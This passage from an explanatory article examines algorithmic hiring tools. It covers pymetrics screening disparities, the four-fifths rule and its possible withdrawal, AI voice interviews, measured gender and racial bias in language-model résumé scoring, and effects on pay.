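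To see what applying more widely would achieve, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with results. Because people do not apply for every kind of job, the researchers also simulated applications only to positions that shared applicants with those each person had chosen. A person would need about 25 applications to cut the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the results were unrelated.

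### The four-fifths rule in American law

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 guidelines that require employers to validate procedures with a disparate impact. Federal agencies issued them to help enforce Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The rule is only a rough guide for deciding which cases deserve a closer look. A challenger can still object to a job-related test by arguing that a less harmful alternative would have worked equally well.

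The federal government has since turned against this approach. Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects rather than intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), the administration also wants to stop requiring tens of thousands of private employers to report their workforce demographics every year.

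Title VII liability for unequal effects would remain if the guidelines were withdrawn, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Applicants can also sue without the agency's help, and a group of them is suing the software company Workday over its hiring tools, as HR Dive notes. Without the guidelines, however, courts and employers would lose an official benchmark for how large a difference has to be to matter.

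### AI interviewers and language models

Newer tools can collect evidence about applicants as well as score it. In their 2025 paper *Voice AI in Firms*, the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported an experiment with a recruitment company and 70,000 applicants. The company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

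The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and raised the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%. Transcripts showed that the interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring. This looks like a more informative signal reaching the same evaluators, which is the change the theory describes. But these results are averages over all applicants, so they don't show whether the gap between equally skilled groups became smaller.

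Language models that score résumés are easier to test for bias, because a researcher can change the name on a résumé and leave the rest the same. An, Huang and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, with about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower scores. With a fixed cut-off score, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

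This kind of test can show unequal treatment of equal résumés, which the pymetrics data cannot. It does not show whether a model's scores reflect something like a belief about skill or something more like a taste. To find out, researchers could add test results to the résumés and check whether the gap shrinks, as it should if it comes from a belief. With software, they can easily repeat such an experiment thousands of times.

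Some of these tools are also very noisy. Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two AI recruitment platforms for its 2026 investigation *Humanless Resources* and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. An employer could recover some of the lost information by scoring each CV several times and using all the scores. The group also found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even when the AI-written CVs left out obvious information. Repeated scoring would not fix that problem.

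### Pay and job assignment

Neither Li, Raymond and Bergman nor Bommasani and colleagues observed what anyone earned. Cowgill's experiment provides indirect evidence about pay. The candidates whom the model found were 12% less likely to have competing offers when they negotiated their salaries, which suggests that other employers had undervalued them. Like the only firm with the better test in the earlier example, their new employer could pay them less than their full value. Li, Raymond and Bergman note that one firm can gain from using their algorithm to find workers whom others overlook, but that the gain may shrink if every firm adopts the same method and has to compete for those workers.

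In the pymetrics data, the vendor's models screened people for specific positions, and the disparities for Black applicants varied by occupation.

| Occupation | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 64 | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 7.3% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 13.9% |
| Management | 34 | 14.7% |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 16.7% |

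Adverse impact was more common in occupations that generally pay better. If employers followed the recommendations, Black workers could end up earning less on average even if every employer paid its own staff equally. But more than half of the positions tested have no occupation code, and the researchers don't know whom the employers hired. They also can't tell whether the recommendations matched people to the wrong jobs, since that depends on how well the rejected applicants would have done.

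An employer could check its beliefs about a group by following Bana's advice, in the interview with Smith, to let a random selection of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. Suppose a firm believes that 30% of group B are high types when half are, and rejects everyone who fails a test that is 80% accurate. It expects about 10% of the group B applicants it rejects to be high types, but 20% are. If it interviews 50 of them at random, and the interviews reveal who is skilled, it will expect to find five high types and will typically find about ten. If its belief were right, it would find ten or more only about one time in 50.
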